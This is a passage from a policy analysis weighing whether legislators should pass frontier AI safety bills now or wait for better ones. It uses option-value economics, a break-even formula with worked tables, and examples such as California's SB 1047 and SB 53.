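Option value can also favor acting now. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two kinds of irreversibility that have opposite effects on when to act. A power company can't get back the money it spends on pollution equipment, which is a reason to wait before requiring it, but if the pollution stays in the air for decades, that is a reason to require the equipment now.

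Developers can't recover what they spend on audits, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Calling both losses irreversible doesn't settle which matters more. Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, since time runs only one way. It is more useful to compare how hard each mistake would be to correct. Colorado replaced its AI law before the main duties began, at some cost to businesses that had prepared. A stolen or released model that can help make a biological weapon would be much harder to deal with.

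However, environmental economics doesn't always favor early action. Sims notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often have a larger effect than irreversible damage. For climate policy, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that early action is better if learning is slow and a tipping point may be close. Frontier AI looks more like the second case, since capabilities can jump within months.

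Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the valley. That assumption doesn't hold for a reporting law, which itself produces information.

### Slowing AI while learning about its harms

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI adoption. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If so, some sectors won't be able to switch back, and the more capable the technology has become, the more damage it will do.

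Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it slightly less likely. In one numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%. The best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows.

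The example also assumes that half of the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60.

Faster progress should mean slower adoption for two reasons. Potential damage grows along with capability, and when future benefits are growing quickly, a short delay loses only a small part of their total value. This result depends on large potential damages, so adoption should speed up instead in sectors where they are small.

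Companies adopt the technology too fast in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster is low enough. A government would have to do either before the danger is certain. The model therefore supports delaying some uses of AI, which is almost the opposite of delaying AI laws.

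The 40- and 60-year figures aren't forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters, and they urge caution about their conclusions. Their model also deals with how many sectors use AI, while a frontier AI bill deals mostly with what a single model can do.

They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed regardless of how much it uses the technology. Gans (2024) changed that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If people discover harms by using AI, faster adoption generally reveals them sooner, and the case for speed is stronger if society can reverse the adoption. This argument is convincing for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. It is much less convincing for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because people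 might not discover the danger until the pandemic had begun.

### A break-even formula

The model below gives a rough estimate of how good the later bill has to be to justify the delay. It is this report's own illustration, not a published result.

Suppose today's bill would have a net benefit of 1 a year for H years, after which it would be obsolete. A later law would be better by a fraction g, so its net benefit would be 1 + g a year. It passes with probability p and starts T years after today's bill would have. Passing today's bill is then worth H, while waiting is worth p(1 + g)(H − T) on average. Dividing both by H, waiting pays only if:

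p(1 + g)(1 − T/H) > 1

If a later bill has a 50% chance of passing (p), the delay is two years (T) and the horizon is ten years (H), then p(1 − T/H) is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the later law must be 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as good as the earlier one. If the chance is 90% and the delay is one year, it must be about 1.23 times as good.

| Chance of passing later (p) | Delay (T) | Required quality if H = 10 years | Required quality if H = 5 years |
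|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 year | 1.23 times as good | 1.39 times |
| 75% | 1 year | 1.48 times | 1.67 times |
| 50% | 2 years | 2.5 times | 3.33 times |
| 23% | 2 years | 5.43 times | 7.25 times |

The horizon matters because AI laws may go out of date quickly. If today's bill would be useful for only five years, a two-year delay would use up 40% of that time.

A LawAI commentary defending SB 1047 and the RAISE Act applied much the same test. It argued that rejecting such bills in favor of a federal law makes sense only if critics can describe a better law (g in the model) and have reason to expect Congress to offer it (p). It found little argument for either, and it called the average AI bill "horrible", so a random replacement would probably be worse.

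The right value of p depends on who is waiting. A prominent failed bill has roughly a 10% to 30% chance of passing in each later Congress, but that estimate comes mostly from bills that never had enough votes. A legislature that has the votes and chooses to wait is in a stronger position. Newsom was too, because he had a willing legislature in 2024 and could decide for himself whether to sign the next bill. But a majority today doesn't guarantee a law later, as the UK's unfulfilled promise shows.

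California passed a later law, SB 53, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Even if he had been certain that would happen, SB 53 would have had to be 11% better than SB 1047 to make up for the year's delay over a ten-year period. Anyone who placed a high value on the duties SB 53 dropped would say it fell short.

Lawmakers usually decide one session at a time whether to keep waiting. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive a general rule for such decisions, which is to wait as long as the reward is growing faster than the discount rate, which includes the risk of losing the reward. Suppose a one-year wait carries a 15% risk of losing the votes for good. With a ten-year horizon, the wait also gives up a tenth of the time the law could be in force. The bill would then have to become about 31% better during that year, since 1/(0.85 × 0.9) ≈ 1.31, and few bills improve that fast.

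### What if legislators can improve today's law?

The formula so far assumes that today's law never changes. Suppose instead that, with probability a, legislators would raise it to the later law's standard after T years. Passing today's bill is then worth more, and waiting pays only if:

p(1 + g)(1 − T/H) > 1 + a·g(1 − T/H)

When p is greater than a, this rearranges to:

g > [1 − p(1 − T/H)] / [(p − a)(1 − T/H)]

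If p is no greater than a, waiting can't be better than passing today's bill, however good the later law is, because passing the bill now brings some benefit immediately and gives at least as good a chance of reaching the higher standard.

With p = 0.9, T = 1, H = 10 and a = 0.5, the top of the fraction is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and the bottom is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the gain must exceed about 53%. If nobody could improve today's law, it would only have to exceed 23%.

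| Chance of improving today's law (a) | Required gain if p = 90% and T = 1 year | Required gain if p = 50% and T = 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 150% |
| 25% | 32% | 300% |
| 50% | 53% | Waiting can't pay |
| 75% | 141% | Waiting can't pay |
| 90% | Waiting can't pay | Waiting can't pay |

An amendment needs roughly the same votes and signature as a new bill, which suggests that a and p should be fairly close. But legislators may feel less urgency once a law exists. None of the three laws that governments passed early and reopened clearly improved overall, so they give little reason to assume that a is high.

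Legislators can also make a law worse. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they would halve today's law's benefit after two years, and no chance that they would improve it. Passing it is then worth 8 over ten years instead of 10. With an even chance of passing, the later law would need to be only twice as good instead of 2.5 times. (This assumes that the later law would escape the same treatment, which is generous to it.)

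### What if today's bill might do harm?

The formula doesn't work for a bill that would do more harm than good, because not passing such a bill is better even if no later law ever passes.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that no legislature can collect the information it would need to write good rules for AI, so central rules will inevitably misfire. There is evidence that legal risk can discourage useful work. Gans cites research finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. But a legislator who accepts the paper's general argument should expect the later law to misfire too, so the argument is a much better reason to pass nothing than to wait for an improved bill.

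A harder case is a bill that will probably help but might do harm. Suppose today's bill has a 75% chance of a net benefit of 2 a year and a 25% chance of a net harm of 2 a year. The average is still a net benefit of 1. After two years, lawmakers find out whether the bill is beneficial or harmful, even if they haven't passed it. The later law is the same bill, which they pass only if it is beneficial.

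| Choice | Average net benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pass now, with no chance of repeal | 10 |
| Pass now, with a 50% chance of repeal after two years if it is harmful | 12 |
| Pass now, with certain repeal after two years if it is harmful | 14 |
| Wait two years, then certainly pass it if it is beneficial | 12 |
| Wait two years, then have a 50% chance of passing it if it is beneficial | 6 |

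If nobody could repeal the bill, waiting would be better as long as the chance of passing it later was above 83%. With a 50% chance of repeal, passing the bill now would be as good as waiting, even if it were certain to pass later. A sunset clause can therefore be very useful when lawmakers are unsure whether a bill will help, though it can also end a good law by accident.

### What if the risk is rising?

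A law that prevents disasters does less good in years when disasters are unlikely. If the benefit of today's bill starts at zero and rises steadily over ten years, the first two years account for only 4% of the total, instead of the 20% they would if the benefit were the same every year. A later law with an even chance of passing must then be about 2.1 times as good as today's bill, instead of 2.5 times.

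That is still a high requirement, because even an otherwise harmless delay leaves a 50% risk that no law passes. The later law must be at least 1/p times as good as the current bill, where p is the chance that it passes, so here it must be at least twice as good. In most of these examples, the risk that no law passes matters more than the years lost to delay.

If the danger is concentrated in the near future, waiting looks much worse. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. Gan separates the risk that builds up each month a dangerous system is in use from the risk of each further step in capability. Most of both risks would fall within a two-year gap between laws. If the dangerous period ended before the later law took effect, no improvement in that law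 could make up for the delay. Gan's scenario rests on judgments about risk, but a legislator can give it some weight without thinking it likely.

Irreversible harm has a similar effect. If there is a 10% chance that a disaster during the gap makes the later law useless, and today's bill would have prevented it, the later law must be about 2.8 times as good as today's bill, up from 2.5 times.

A law can also take years to become effective. *Radical Optionality* warns that governments need a long time to build the capacity to govern AI well. In Fagan and Khan's model, the best date for a preventive law is earlier if the public's own precautions depend on its timing. An auditing firm, for example, has more reason to train staff for a duty that starts next year than for one that may never exist.

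### Would a disaster make waiting less risky?

Some lawmakers may expect an accident to create the votes they lack. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious accident during a two-year wait, and that it would raise the chance of passing a later law from 50% to 90%. The average chance of passage becomes 58%, and the later law would have to be about 2.2 times as good as today's, rather than 2.5 times. This ignores the damage from the accident, which counts against waiting if today's law might have prevented it.

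An accident would also make it easier to strengthen an existing law. Suppose the chance of improving today's law is normally 25% but would also rise to 90% after an accident, for an average of 38%. The later law would then have to be about 4.35 times as good, compared with four times if there were no possibility of an accident. That possibility therefore makes waiting slightly less attractive in this example, because it helps amendments more than it helps new bills.

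### What if the first law affects the second?

A weak first law could lower a by making a stronger law less likely, or raise it by making one more likely. If today's law would completely block a better one, a would be zero, its lowest possible value, and the original formula already covers that case. Even then, a later law with an even chance of passing after two years would have to be 2.5 times as good as today's.

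A federal law can also displace stronger state laws, which reduces its net benefit from the start. Suppose a federal bill creates duties worth 1 a year but displaces state duties worth 0.4, for a net benefit of 0.6. In the same example, a later law that left the state duties alone would need a net benefit of 1.5 a year, rather than 2.5, to justify waiting. If the state duties were worth more than the federal ones, the bill's net benefit would be negative and Congress should not pass it.
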